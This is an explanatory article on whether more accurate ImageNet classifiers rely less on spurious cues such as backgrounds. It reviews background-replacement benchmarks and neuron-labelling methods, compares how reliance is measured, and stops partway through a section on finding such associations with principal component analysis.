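# Do better image classifiers rely on fewer spurious associations?

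## What a spurious association is, and what "fewer" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs the name of a class, such as "hummingbird" or "fireboat". Engineers train a neural network to do this by showing it many labelled photographs and adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn any rule that produces those matches. The rule depends partly on the object, but it may also depend on things that tend to surround the object, such as the grass under a cow. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify cows well on grassland but fail when the cow is on a beach.

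Classifiers have meanwhile become far more accurate on the standard benchmarks. Whether they also rely less on grass depends partly on what one counts, and people have counted different things.

### ImageNet and the models that compete on it

Most of the evidence comes from a 1,000-class subset of ImageNet that its makers chose for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the subset's size since 2012 as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with one label. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images whose highest-scoring predicted class matches the label. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) instead reports top-1 error, the share that don't match, and mostly uses the validation images for testing because the organisers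 withheld the test labels.

The organisers collected the validation and test images with the same search-engine strategy as the training images and then split them at random. If people like to photograph hummingbirds at bird feeders, feeders will appear in the training, validation and test images.

Most of the comparisons involve two kinds of network, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a convolutional network, each layer combines values from small neighbourhoods of the layer beneath and applies the same operation everywhere in the image. A vision transformer has much less of this structure built in. It cuts the image into square patches, treats them like the words of a sentence, and can combine information from any of them from the first layer on. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) found that a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet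 scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. It caught up after pretraining, which means training on a larger dataset before training on the benchmark's own classes. One such dataset, ImageNet-21k, has about 21,000 classes and 14 million images.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of one network that encodes images and one that encodes text. CLIP learned to match images with their captions from 400 million pairs. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's encoding with those of the class names and chooses the closest, a method called zero-shot classification. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training examples. It therefore cannot have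 picked up ImageNet's peculiarities from ImageNet's training set, though photographs elsewhere on the web presumably have feeders in them too.

### From a correlation to a harmful association

A cue is any visible feature of an image that a classifier can use. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) divide cues into core features, which are always part of the object that the class names, and spurious features, which tend to appear alongside the object but are not part of it. Their example of a spurious feature is fingers in pictures of the class "band aid". For "hummingbird", the beak is a core feature and a feeder is a spurious one. A spurious association is a learned link between a class and a spurious feature.

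*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) instead defines spurious correlations as those with predictive power on the training distribution but not on the test distribution. By that definition, the feeder is not spurious when the test uses ImageNet's own validation images, because it predicts "hummingbird" there too. Singla and Feizi's definition seems better for a question about benchmark scores, since it does not change with the choice of test set. But it is not fully precise, because someone must decide what belongs to an object. Singla and Feizi settled this by majority vote among five crowd workers, who saw the highlighted region and said whether it was the main object, a separate object or background.

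A cue can appear with a class in photographs without any classifier having learned the link, and a classifier can learn the link without making errors because of it. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, distinguish these conditions using the example of hummingbirds and feeders. Let C be the set of images that contain a hummingbird and S the set that contain a feeder. The feeder is a correlated feature when both C ∩ S and S \ C are non-empty, meaning that some images show both and some show a feeder without a hummingbird. One photograph of each kind would satisfy this definition, so the more important requirement is their added condition that the two occur together frequently. ImageNet meets that condition, with a feeder visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of one in another 15%.

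The correlation between feeders and hummingbirds in photographs becomes a spurious association once a classifier uses the feeder as evidence for the class. This is not necessarily a fault. People also recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, though their judgements suffer much less than classifiers' do when the surroundings are missing. The association becomes harmful when a classifier labels a picture of a feeder "hummingbird" even though there is no bird in it. Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs on which several ImageNet classifiers make this mistake.

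This kind of harm can occur without lowering the benchmark score. A classifier that labels every feeder as a hummingbird loses no accuracy on ImageNet if every feeder in the validation set appears with a hummingbird. In contrast, jets of water occur in both the "fireboat" and "fountain" classes, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats, and those mistakes do lower the score.

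In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) use the same distinctions and build a benchmark of generated dog pictures in which the correlation reverses at test time. In the easiest version, most training images of bulldogs have a desert background and most training images of labradors have a dirt background. In the test images, every bulldog is on dirt and every labrador is in the desert.

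A classifier that fails such a test has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that rests on a spurious association and works on the benchmark but fails when the cue and the class come apart. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy case. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout and fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller. No score on pictures with the old layout can tell these three rules apart. (A convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, so the design of the network has some say in which shortcuts are open to it.)

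### Three readings of "fewer"

Read literally, "fewer spurious associations" refers to an association count, which is the number of class and cue pairs that a stated detection method finds in a classifier. The method must be stated because the count depends heavily on it. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) finds 630 spurious pairs across 357 ImageNet classes, while Neuhaus and colleagues, using stricter criteria, find 322 across 233 classes. Each search used a different ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. Since counts from two procedures can differ by a factor of almost two, a difference between two classifiers means little unless the same procedure produced both counts. Researchers also tend to search a single network, the reference model, and then test whether other classifiers share its associations. This misses any association that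 only the other classifiers have.

"Fewer" can also mean less reliance, measured by how much a classifier's output changes when someone adds, removes or replaces a spurious cue. A classifier with thirty spurious associations may give each so little weight that it relies on them less than a classifier that has only three but fails without them.

One can also count the errors that spurious cues cause. This number depends on the pictures as much as on the classifier, since an association only produces errors on pictures where the cue appears without the class or the class without the cue. It also depends on the classifier's other sources of error. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) points out that weak classifiers, for instance on dog breeds, often fail because they have not learned the task properly or confuse similar classes, and that it makes less sense to blame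 their errors on spurious cues.

An invented example shows how these readings can disagree. An older classifier gets 300 of 1,000 test images wrong. A fixed procedure finds 40 spurious associations in it, removing a spurious cue lowers its confidence in the right class by 10 points on average, and 60 of its errors are due to such cues. Its successor gets only 100 images wrong. The same procedure finds 25 spurious associations, removing a cue lowers confidence by 30 points on average, and 30 errors are due to such cues. The successor has fewer spurious associations, and they cause fewer errors. But it relies on its cues three times as heavily, and the share of its errors due to them is 30%, up from 20%. It can rely more heavily on these cues and still make fewer errors because the cue and the class still occur together in most test images, where this reliance does no harm.

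### Why accuracy and reliance could move either way

Could one work out the answer without measuring anything? It seems not.

On one side, a more accurate classifier may have become more accurate by using such cues. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) observe in *Noise or Signal* that a model can raise its score with any correlation between images and labels that generalises to the test set, and the feeder is such a correlation. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, regardless of which cue produced the right answer, so the network tends to use the spurious cue if it is easier to learn. They also describe a "simplicity bias", a tendency to learn a simple pattern such as a background rather than a complex one such as the object, even when both predict the label equally well.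 Relying on the spurious cue lowers worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of class and cue that the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. A stronger network is presumably better at finding useful patterns of every sort, including spurious ones such as the feeder.

On the other hand, the better a classifier recognises the bird itself, the less it gains from using the feeder. Suppose it recognises the bird by its own features in a share p of hummingbird images, a feeder appears in a share q of them, and the two are independent. Accepting the feeder as evidence then lets it classify a further q(1 − p) of the images correctly. With q at 15% and p at 80%, accuracy on the class rises from 80% to 83%. With p at 98%, the gain is only 0.3 points.

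The weak step in this second argument is from "needs it less" to "uses it less", because a network may well keep using a cue it no longer needs. In ImageNet's training set, the hummingbird feeder appears only in hummingbird images, so using it is never penalized, even when it helps very little. The usual loss function also keeps falling as a correct prediction becomes more confident, so using the feeder still lowers the loss slightly when the classifier would have identified the bird without it. Xiao and colleagues did find that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee this.

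Large pretrained models may worsen or reduce the effects of spurious correlations, depending on the task and its relation to the training data, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. ImageNet-21k has a class for bird feeders, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish the feeder from the bird. A larger collection without such a class might only contain more hummingbirds at feeders, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that size alone does not remove the opportunities for shortcuts. Equal accuracy also does not imply reliance on the same associations. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* compares two classifiers that both do well at the same task, involving glasses, and finds that they rely on quite distinct spurious patterns.

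### Three ways of stating reliance

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls measuring reliance on spurious associations in natural photographs an open problem. One approach estimates how much each pixel of an unaltered image contributed to the prediction, then reports the percentage of the total that falls on the background. More often, researchers alter the cue and compare accuracy before and after. If *a* is accuracy on the ordinary images and *b* is accuracy on the altered ones, they can report *b* itself, the drop in points *a* − *b*, or the relative drop (*a* − *b*)/*a*. Two hypothetical models show that the choice matters.

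| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy on altered images | 56% | 74% |
| Drop in points | 14 | 16 |
| Relative drop | 20% | 17.8% |

B is the better choice for classifying altered images, since it gets 74% of them right against A's 56%. But B's lead may only mean that it is better at classifying images in general. The drop in percentage points measures the net loss as a share of all test images, and B does worse on it. The relative drop measures the net loss as a share of the images the model originally got right, and B does slightly better on it. B does worse again on the relative increase in errors. Its error rate rises from 10% to 26%, a factor of 2.6, while A's rises from 30% to 44%, a factor of about 1.5.

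The drop in points favors weak models. A classifier with 12% accuracy cannot lose more than 12 points, and one that guesses at random loses none. For the same reason, the drop in points is the strictest of the three standards for an accurate model. If the more accurate of two models has the smaller drop in points, it must also have the smaller relative drop, and if it has the smaller relative drop, it must also have the higher accuracy on altered images. The reverse implications do not hold. B meets the two easier standards but not the strictest, so a paper could use it as evidence for either answer. The background gap, a common measure, is a drop in points. It equals accuracy with backgrounds from the right class minus accuracy with backgrounds from random classes.

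Work on robustness often uses another comparison. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) measures "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ordinary accuracy would predict. If other models with 90% ordinary accuracy averaged 77% on the altered images, B would fall 3 points short. This is a sensible way to judge a training method, but it is less useful for deciding whether higher accuracy itself brings less reliance on spurious associations, because it subtracts the trend that would show this.

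## Replacing the background and keeping the object

Researchers can test whether a classifier uses the background by pasting the same object onto a different background and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2020 with ImageNet-9, a set of altered ImageNet pictures, and used it to define the background gap, which measures only reliance on backgrounds. The gap doesn't count spurious associations, and it covers errors only on altered pictures.

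### How ImageNet-9 takes a picture apart

Xiao and colleagues merged 370 ImageNet classes into nine coarse ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They did this because they needed pictures in which an annotator had drawn a box around the object, and ImageNet has too few of those to test its original classes separately. Each coarse class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

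They then separated objects from backgrounds with GrabCut, an algorithm that finds an object's outline inside its box, and manually removed test images with bad outlines. They recombined the objects and backgrounds into several test sets, of which these are the most relevant here.

| Test set | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | unaltered | unaltered |
| Mixed-Same | cut out and pasted | from a random image of the same class |
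| Mixed-Rand | cut out and pasted | from a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | cut out and pasted | from a random image of the next class in the list |
| Only-BG-T | removed | unaltered, with strips of background tiled over the hole |

The background carries no information about the object's class in Mixed-Rand, but it carries a great deal in Mixed-Next, where every bird appears in front of a background from the same wrong class. These backgrounds mislead a model trained on ordinary photographs, but a ResNet-50 trained on Mixed-Next pictures learned to exploit them. It scored 78% on new Mixed-Next pictures and only 48% on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds matched the object's class.

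Subtracting accuracy on Mixed-Rand from accuracy on Mixed-Same gives the effect of the background's class. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this is 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points. Images in both sets have rough edges and small traces of the old background from cutting and pasting, and these defects could lower accuracy by themselves. The original images don't have them, so subtracting Mixed-Rand accuracy from the network's 96.2% accuracy on the originals would mix the two effects. That difference is 19.9 points, but 13.9 of them are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still comes from the right class.

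This may be slightly too strict. A duck moved from a pond to a forest still counts as Mixed-Same if the forest comes from another bird picture, so the 13.9 points include some real reliance on backgrounds.

### The gap as ImageNet accuracy rises

Xiao and colleagues tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet. The table identifies each network by its top-1 ImageNet accuracy. The relative drop is the background gap divided by accuracy on Mixed-Same.

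| ImageNet top-1 | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Relative drop | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 19.5% | 15.7% |
| 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 14.9% | 11.9% |
| 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 7.3% | 17.8% |
| 78.5% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 10.6% | 20.7% |
| 80.0% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 9.1% | 20.6% |

The most accurate network relies less on the background than the least accurate one by all three measures, but reliance doesn't fall with every increase in accuracy. The ResNet-50, in the middle at 77.6% accuracy, has the smallest gap. EfficientNet-B0 is almost exactly as accurate, at 77.2%, but its gap is twice as large. With 4,050 test images, the sampling error of each accuracy is well under one point, so the choice of images can't explain a difference that large, and something other than accuracy must be causing it.

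Five networks is also a very small sample. The rank correlation between accuracy and gap is −0.7, where −1 would mean that their orders were exactly opposite. Randomly ordering the five gaps would give a correlation at least this negative 12% of the time.

### Better at reading backgrounds, less often misled

However, the last column of the table shows that with the object gone, the most accurate networks are right slightly more often than the least accurate one. Xiao and colleagues fitted lines to accuracy on each test set and concluded that better models extract more information from backgrounds but are also more robust to misleading ones.

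These findings are compatible because the background is the only evidence in Only-BG-T, whereas Mixed-Rand images also contain an object that can support a different label. Suppose a weak network gets 2 units of evidence for "bird" from a bird and 3 units for "fish" from an underwater scene, so it labels the combination "fish". A stronger network might get 6 units from the bird and 4 from the scene, which would make it better at classifying both the empty scene and the combination. The measurements fit this explanation, since accuracy rises by 4.9 points on Only-BG-T and by 21.5 points on Mixed-Rand from the least to the most accurate network.

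The rise on Only-BG-T is the weaker of the two findings. It is uneven, with EfficientNet-B0 at 11.9%, close to the 11.1% expected from random guessing among nine classes. The tiled patch also shows how large the missing object was. A network trained only on cut-out objects against black still scored about 23% on Only-BG-T, more than any of the five networks in the table, so some of their improvement could come from better use of object size.

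### Networks trained on the nine classes alone

Xiao and colleagues also trained five networks from scratch on all the ImageNet pictures in the nine coarse classes, with or without boxes. Both findings are clearer in these networks. As accuracy on the original test images rises from 86.7% to 97.6%, the gaps are 22.0, 17.3, 14.3, 12.6 and 13.0 points. Accuracy on Only-BG-T goes from 41.5% to 45.7% without falling at any step.

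These gaps are much larger than those of the ImageNet-trained networks. A ResNet-50 has a gap of 14.3 points after training on nine classes and 6.0 after training on the full thousand. The difference comes mostly from Mixed-Same, where the background matches the object's class and the nine-class network scores 89.9% against 82.3%. On Mixed-Rand, where the background is random, the two networks score 75.6% and 76.3%, so accuracy on Mixed-Rand alone would show hardly any difference in how much they rely on backgrounds.

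Xiao and colleagues tested whether learning fine distinctions, such as those between 116 kinds of dog, makes a network rely on the object. They kept the training pictures fixed and relabelled them with 9 to 144 classes. The finest labels reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, to 13.3.

Another possible explanation for the smaller gap after training on ImageNet is that ImageNet has more pictures. The paper reports that the gap stayed almost unchanged when the number of training pictures varied sixteenfold, from a quarter of ImageNet-9's size to four times it. But in its full table of results, a ResNet-50 has a gap of 20.2 points after training on ImageNet-9 and 14.3 after training on the version with about four times as many pictures. Pictures of the other 630 classes may also help, but the paper didn't test this. It describes the difference between the two training sets as an open question.

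Of the methods tested, only training on Mixed-Rand pictures closed the gap further than ImageNet training did. Adversarial training, for instance, did not help. The network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand, so it had no gap. But it scored only 73.2% on original images, nearly 13 points below the 86.0% of a network trained on the unaltered versions. A 

low gap beside a low accuracy may therefore reflect a method that reduced reliance on backgrounds but made the network worse at classifying ordinary images.

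### The worst background for each object

An average over random backgrounds can hide how bad the worst ones are. Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's, and found at least one for 87.5% of objects. Some backgrounds mislead the classifier on many objects. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, and at least one insect background did so for 67% of non-insect objects.

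This search measures what can go wrong when someone picks the background to cause failure. Among unaltered test images, only 3% had a background that seemed to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The search also doesn't compare more and less accurate models, so it provides little evidence on whether better classifiers rely less on backgrounds.

Xiao and colleagues report that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needs the background to classify about 35% of images correctly. They count an image if the network classifies the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly. But this comparison doesn't use Mixed-Same as a control. The same network's accuracy drops 12 points from Original to Mixed-Same, so 35% is probably too high.

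### Forty classifiers and one hard pairing

A much larger comparison supports the downward trend. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, each from a different architecture family, with accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%.

The pictures combine eight kinds of object, such as cats, trucks and airplanes, with eight kinds of background, such as grass, sea and buildings. The objects and backgrounds come from COCO, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. A pairing assigns each kind of object a different kind of background, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. Li split the classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy and used one half to find the hardest pairing, the one with the lowest mean accuracy. Li then tested the other half on that pairing and on 200 random ones made from the same objects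 and backgrounds.

The hardest of 40,320 pairings will look hard partly by luck, so Li repeated the test on 1,600 new photographs. The 14 classifiers that passed a check on the effects of pasting averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one, a drop of 6.6 points.

Less accurate classifiers generally lost more accuracy when the background was replaced. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the drop was −0.91 over 18 classifiers on the first photographs and −0.80 over 14 on the new ones. On the new photographs, MobileNetV3-Small, with 67.6% on ImageNet, lost 8.5 points, and EVA Giant, with 88.9%, lost 4.6. There were exceptions here too. VGG-16 (73.4%) lost 11.5 points, more than the less accurate MobileNetV3-Small, and FocalNet-B (83.8%) lost 1.8, less than the more accurate EVA Giant. Measuring the drop in points favours weak classifiers because they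 have less accuracy to lose, so the fact that they still tended to lose more is fairly strong evidence that better classifiers rely less on the background.

It isn't clear that accuracy is the cause. Five of the 20 classifiers in the tested half, mostly the more accurate ones, were also trained on data beyond ImageNet's thousand classes. These five lost 4.6 points on the new photographs, while the other 15 lost 7.2.

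The hardest pairing is also only partly a test of unfamiliar backgrounds. Most of the drop comes from trucks on the sea and airplanes in front of buildings. The sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs, but buildings appear in 37% of its airplane photographs. Yet putting a building behind an airplane instead of flat grey lowered the accuracy of the classifiers that chose the pairing by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by 4. These classifiers may associate airplanes with the sky or buildings with buses, or buildings may just be cluttered. Accuracy on the pairing cannot separate these explanations. Without airplanes, trucks, buildings and sea, the drop on new photographs shrinks to 3.0 points, with an uncertainty range that starts at only 0.6.

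### Backgrounds at increasing distance

Mixed-Rand treats all wrong backgrounds alike, although a forest is surely less misleading behind a fox than behind a submarine. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) grades backgrounds on a scale instead of sorting them into right and wrong.

Bersch and colleagues took the scale from classifiers. The last layer of a network holds a list of weights for each class, and the lists for similar classes point in similar directions. The distance between two classes is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. They rescaled these distances and averaged them over ten networks. They then removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. For each background, they ranked the new objects by distance from the original object's class. If the original object was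 a hen, other birds would rank near the top and most furniture far down.

Across about 954,000 such pictures, all 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. Between the nearest 25 ranks and the farthest 25, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points depending on the model, with a mean of 14.5. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP.

Their results bear on accuracy only indirectly. On scales taken from other networks, the vision transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/32 lost about 14 points each, and ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 about 9. This agrees with the trend, since the first two are smaller or use coarser patches, and such models usually score lower on ImageNet. There is also some sign of the double finding. With the object removed, the BEiT and ConvNeXt families, which contain some of the strongest models in the set, named its class most often. A group of 21 models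 that includes both families lost 13.3 points with distance on average, while six ResNets and EfficientNets lost 17.2. However, these are averages over mixed groups and do not test the effect of accuracy.

The decline is also an average over backgrounds, and for 76 of the 260, accuracy was higher with more distant objects. These were more often rooms, roads and other human settings, whereas natural scenes caused most of the interference. The decline depends on how one defines distance, too. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the same pictures by distance in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, accuracy fell and then rose again. So the result concerns similarity as classifiers represent it, which may not match a person's idea of a suitable background.

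They also examined which class each image patch favoured in one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In some errors, many patches identified the object correctly but the network's final answer was wrong. The correct class was still among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. These errors resemble the competition between object and background evidence described earlier. But most of the decline with distance came from errors in which few patches identified the object. A mismatched background therefore seems to interfere with recognising the object more often than it overrides correct recognition.

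### Small objects and objects in corners

ImageNet's objects are mostly central and fill about half the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) studied what happens when objects are smaller or off-centre. To build their dataset, Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they shrank each object to 56, 84 or 112 pixels across in a 224-by-224 picture and placed it in the centre or the top right corner. The background is either the object's own, with the original object painted out, or one from a random image.

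The effect of the background depends heavily on the object's size. For a ResNet-50 and a central object, switching from the object's own background to a random one lowers accuracy by 16.6 points when the object is 112 pixels in size and by 34 points when it is 56. A benchmark whose objects fill half the frame will therefore understate how much the same classifier relies on the background in images of distant animals or small products.

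With accuracy, the pattern is less orderly than in ImageNet-9. These are the results for central objects at 112 pixels.

| Model | ImageNet top-1 | Own background | Random background | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 72.4% | 55.8% | 16.6 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6% | 72.7% | 45.5% | 27.2 |
| MViTv2 | 83.8% | 70.5% | 48.0% | 22.5 |
| Hiera | 84.5% | 74.1% | 47.3% | 26.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 |

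ConvNeXt-Base is the most accurate on ImageNet and does best here, but it is the only one of the five models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Among the other four, ResNet-50 is the least accurate on ImageNet but has the smallest drop, and it has the highest accuracy in five of the six combinations of size and position with random backgrounds.

The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. Fatima and colleagues tested another ResNet-50, trained with heavy data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, for example by erasing regions or blending two images. It reaches 80.3% on ImageNet, about the same as the one in the table, but only 45.1% on the central objects with random backgrounds. Compared with a ResNet-50 trained without augmentation, it gains 4.2 points on ImageNet, but its drop on these pictures is 27.8 points instead of 19.3, so here the change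 raised both benchmark accuracy and reliance on the background.

ResNet-50's advantage depends on how the objects were cut out, however. Fatima and colleagues pasted whole rectangles, which included some of the original background around each object. When they instead used an automatic tool to cut along the object's outline, ResNet-50 had the lowest accuracy of all the models on random backgrounds at every size, as long as the object was in the centre. At 112 pixels it scored 31.3%, while the three other models trained only on ImageNet's thousand classes scored between 33.0% and 39.2%. Of those four, it still had the smallest drop in percentage points, but not the smallest relative drop. Fatima and colleagues preferred rectangles because the outlines were poor for thin objects such as insects. Because the ordering of the models changes with the cutting method, it is weak evidence about which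 model relies least on backgrounds.

A second version of the dataset has a different problem because its backgrounds were chosen to be ones that ConvNeXt-Base recognizes well, which biases the comparison against that model. It puts ten object classes, nine of them dog breeds, on backgrounds from classes such as volleyball and snorkel, which ConvNeXt-Base could name with the object removed. On 112-pixel objects in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base scored 17.0%, compared with 28.6% for ResNet-50.

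### Whether pasted pictures are a fair test

An image of a truck pasted onto open sea at a fixed size, with a slightly jagged outline, doesn't look like a real photograph. A classifier might fail on it for that reason, even if it doesn't particularly rely on roads to recognize trucks.

All four studies address this by comparing pasted images with other pasted images. The control is Mixed-Same for ImageNet-9, random pairings for Li, and near objects for Bersch and colleagues. Fatima and colleagues paste the shrunken object back onto its own background. This control is less complete, because a rectangle of grass stands out less on its original lawn than on a random street.

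Subtraction removes the direct effect of pasting on accuracy, but pasting could still affect the gap indirectly. If a jagged outline makes the object harder to recognise, the classifier may rely on the background more than it would in a real photograph. A network that handles cut-outs badly would then have a larger gap for reasons unrelated to any association it has learned. The ImageNet-9 results do not rule this out. The five ImageNet-trained networks lose between 11.4 and 21.3 points of accuracy when moving from original images to Mixed-Same. This drop is larger than the background gap for every network, and it also tends to be smaller for the more accurate ones. So the gap might shrink with accuracy partly because more accurate networks handle cut-outs better.

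Li checks the effect of pasting by blending each object back over its own surroundings and excluding any classifier whose number of correct answers changes by more than 8 out of 800. The rank correlations of −0.91 and −0.80 come only from classifiers that passed, so differences in tolerance for pasting are unlikely to explain them. However, the check limits only the net change, so a classifier could pass while losing some correct answers and gaining others. Softening the outlines reduced the drop only slightly, from 6.5 points to 6.2 over all 20 classifiers in the tested half.

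Bersch and colleagues used statistics for the same purpose. They measured 18 properties of the pasted objects, such as size, position and the complexity of the outline, and found that none varied much with distance. After they adjusted for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out, the mean decline shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9, and all 35 models still showed a decline. So about a third of the original effect came from some cut-outs being harder than others. Also adjusting for how sharply the object's edge stood out from the scene made almost no further difference.

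## Finding and counting the associations a classifier has learned

Replacing backgrounds measures how heavily a classifier relies on one kind of cue, which the experimenters choose in advance. Counting associations requires searching the classifier for links that nobody specified beforehand, such as the one between feeders and hummingbirds. The most direct way to learn whether better classifiers have fewer such links would be to run the same search on each of many classifiers and plot the counts against accuracy. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the evidence on counts is indirect.

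### Comparisons that come close

*SpurLens* (2025) runs the same detector on each of five multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. It covers 100 ImageNet classes, with 32 possible spurious cues that GPT-4 proposed. For each model and class, it reports the cue whose presence makes the largest difference to accuracy. For the tench, a fish, this cue is a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for the other two. The differences in accuracy for this class range from 5.3 to 22.0 points.

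These figures don't show how many associations a model has learned, because a model with one strong association for a class can have the same largest gap as a model with twenty. The largest of 32 gaps is also likely to be above zero by chance. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the images and each of the two accuracies in a comparison comes from 50 images. Their difference then has a standard error of 6 points, and the largest of 32 independent differences would average about 12 points even if no cue had any effect. The real gaps aren't independent because they share images, which probably lowers that average, but some of the disagreement about the tench may still be noise.

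*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies one detector to three vision transformers over the whole ImageNet validation set, but it scores individual images and compares the models on the 26,317 that all three classify correctly. This makes the comparison more controlled, but every model is 100% accurate on those images, so the comparison can't show an effect of accuracy. The study separately analyses the images that at least one model misclassified.

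*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) matches a network's internal features with lists of valid and spurious concepts. It does this for the class "ox" in a ResNet-50 and, separately, in a VGG-16, an older convolutional network. This procedure could produce a count of spurious associations for each model, but two models and one class are too few to establish a trend. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows models as accuracy rises, but it counts errors rather than spurious associations.

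Most of what is known about counts comes instead from methods that search a single classifier thoroughly.

### Labelling the neurons of one network

Singla and Feizi's method starts from how a network computes its answer. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 turns an image into 2,048 numbers, one for each neuron. For each class, the final layer multiplies each number by a weight specific to that neuron and class, then adds the products to get the class's logit, which is its raw score before conversion into a probability. If φ_j(x) is the output of neuron j for image x and w_kj is its weight for class k, the neuron contributes w_kj φ_j(x) to the logit for class k.

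The method averages this contribution over the training images that the network assigns to the class and keeps the five neurons with the highest averages. For each neuron, people then look at the five images of the class that activate it most, with a heatmap of the responsible region. They also see a copy of each image altered to activate the neuron more strongly, which exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to. They use these images to label the neuron core or spurious for that class.

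Singla and Feizi labelled 232 classes in this way. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, giving 5,000 class-neuron pairs. People judged 630 of these (12.6%) to be spurious. The team also checked whether the heatmaps highlighted the same cue across the 20% of the class's images that most activated the neuron, and 95.3% of the pairs passed. This is good evidence that the neurons respond consistently, but it doesn't test whether people labelled them correctly or whether the cue alone would change the classifier's answer.

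Each class can contribute at most five associations to the total, so a class with twelve spurious cues would look the same as a class with five. The 630 pairs all describe one reference model, a ResNet-50 that is robust, meaning it withstands small malicious changes to an image. The method needs a robust model because altering an image to activate a neuron in an ordinary network mostly adds meaningless noise.

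To study a new dataset, Moayeri and colleagues keep the neurons of the existing robust network and fit only a new final layer, which takes much less compute than training a new robust network. In a collection of face photographs, they found that suits and ties were linked to the class "male" and the colour pink to "female". But every count made this way depends on the same 2,048 neurons, so it misses any cue that none of them responds to.

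### Looking for variation within a class

Ranking neurons by their average contribution tends to miss cues that appear in only some images. Suppose a feeder appears in 15% of images and adds 4 units to the hummingbird logit in each of them, while another feature adds 1 unit in every image. The feeder's average contribution is only 0.6, so it ranks lower. But its contribution has a variance across images of 4² × 0.15 × 0.85 = 2.04, while the other feature's variance is zero.

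Neuhaus and colleagues therefore search for variation. For each image of class k, they write the 2,048 contributions w_kj φ_j(x) as a list ψ(x). They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of lists varies most. Each direction v is itself a list of 2,048 numbers and can combine many neurons. If ψ̄ is the average list for the class and Σv is the sum of the entries of v, the direction contributes

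α(x) = (Σv) × v · (ψ(x) − ψ̄)

to the logit. The contributions of all the directions, plus a constant, add up exactly to the logit of the class. So α(x) measures how much the classifier's score for "hummingbird" rises because of whatever the direction responds to, such as a feeder.

To see what that is, the researchers start from a plain grey image and change it within a fixed budget to make α as large as possible. They do this for the 128 directions with the most variance and keep the ten whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. If this process turns the grey image into a picture of a feeder, and the network classifies that picture as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger the label.

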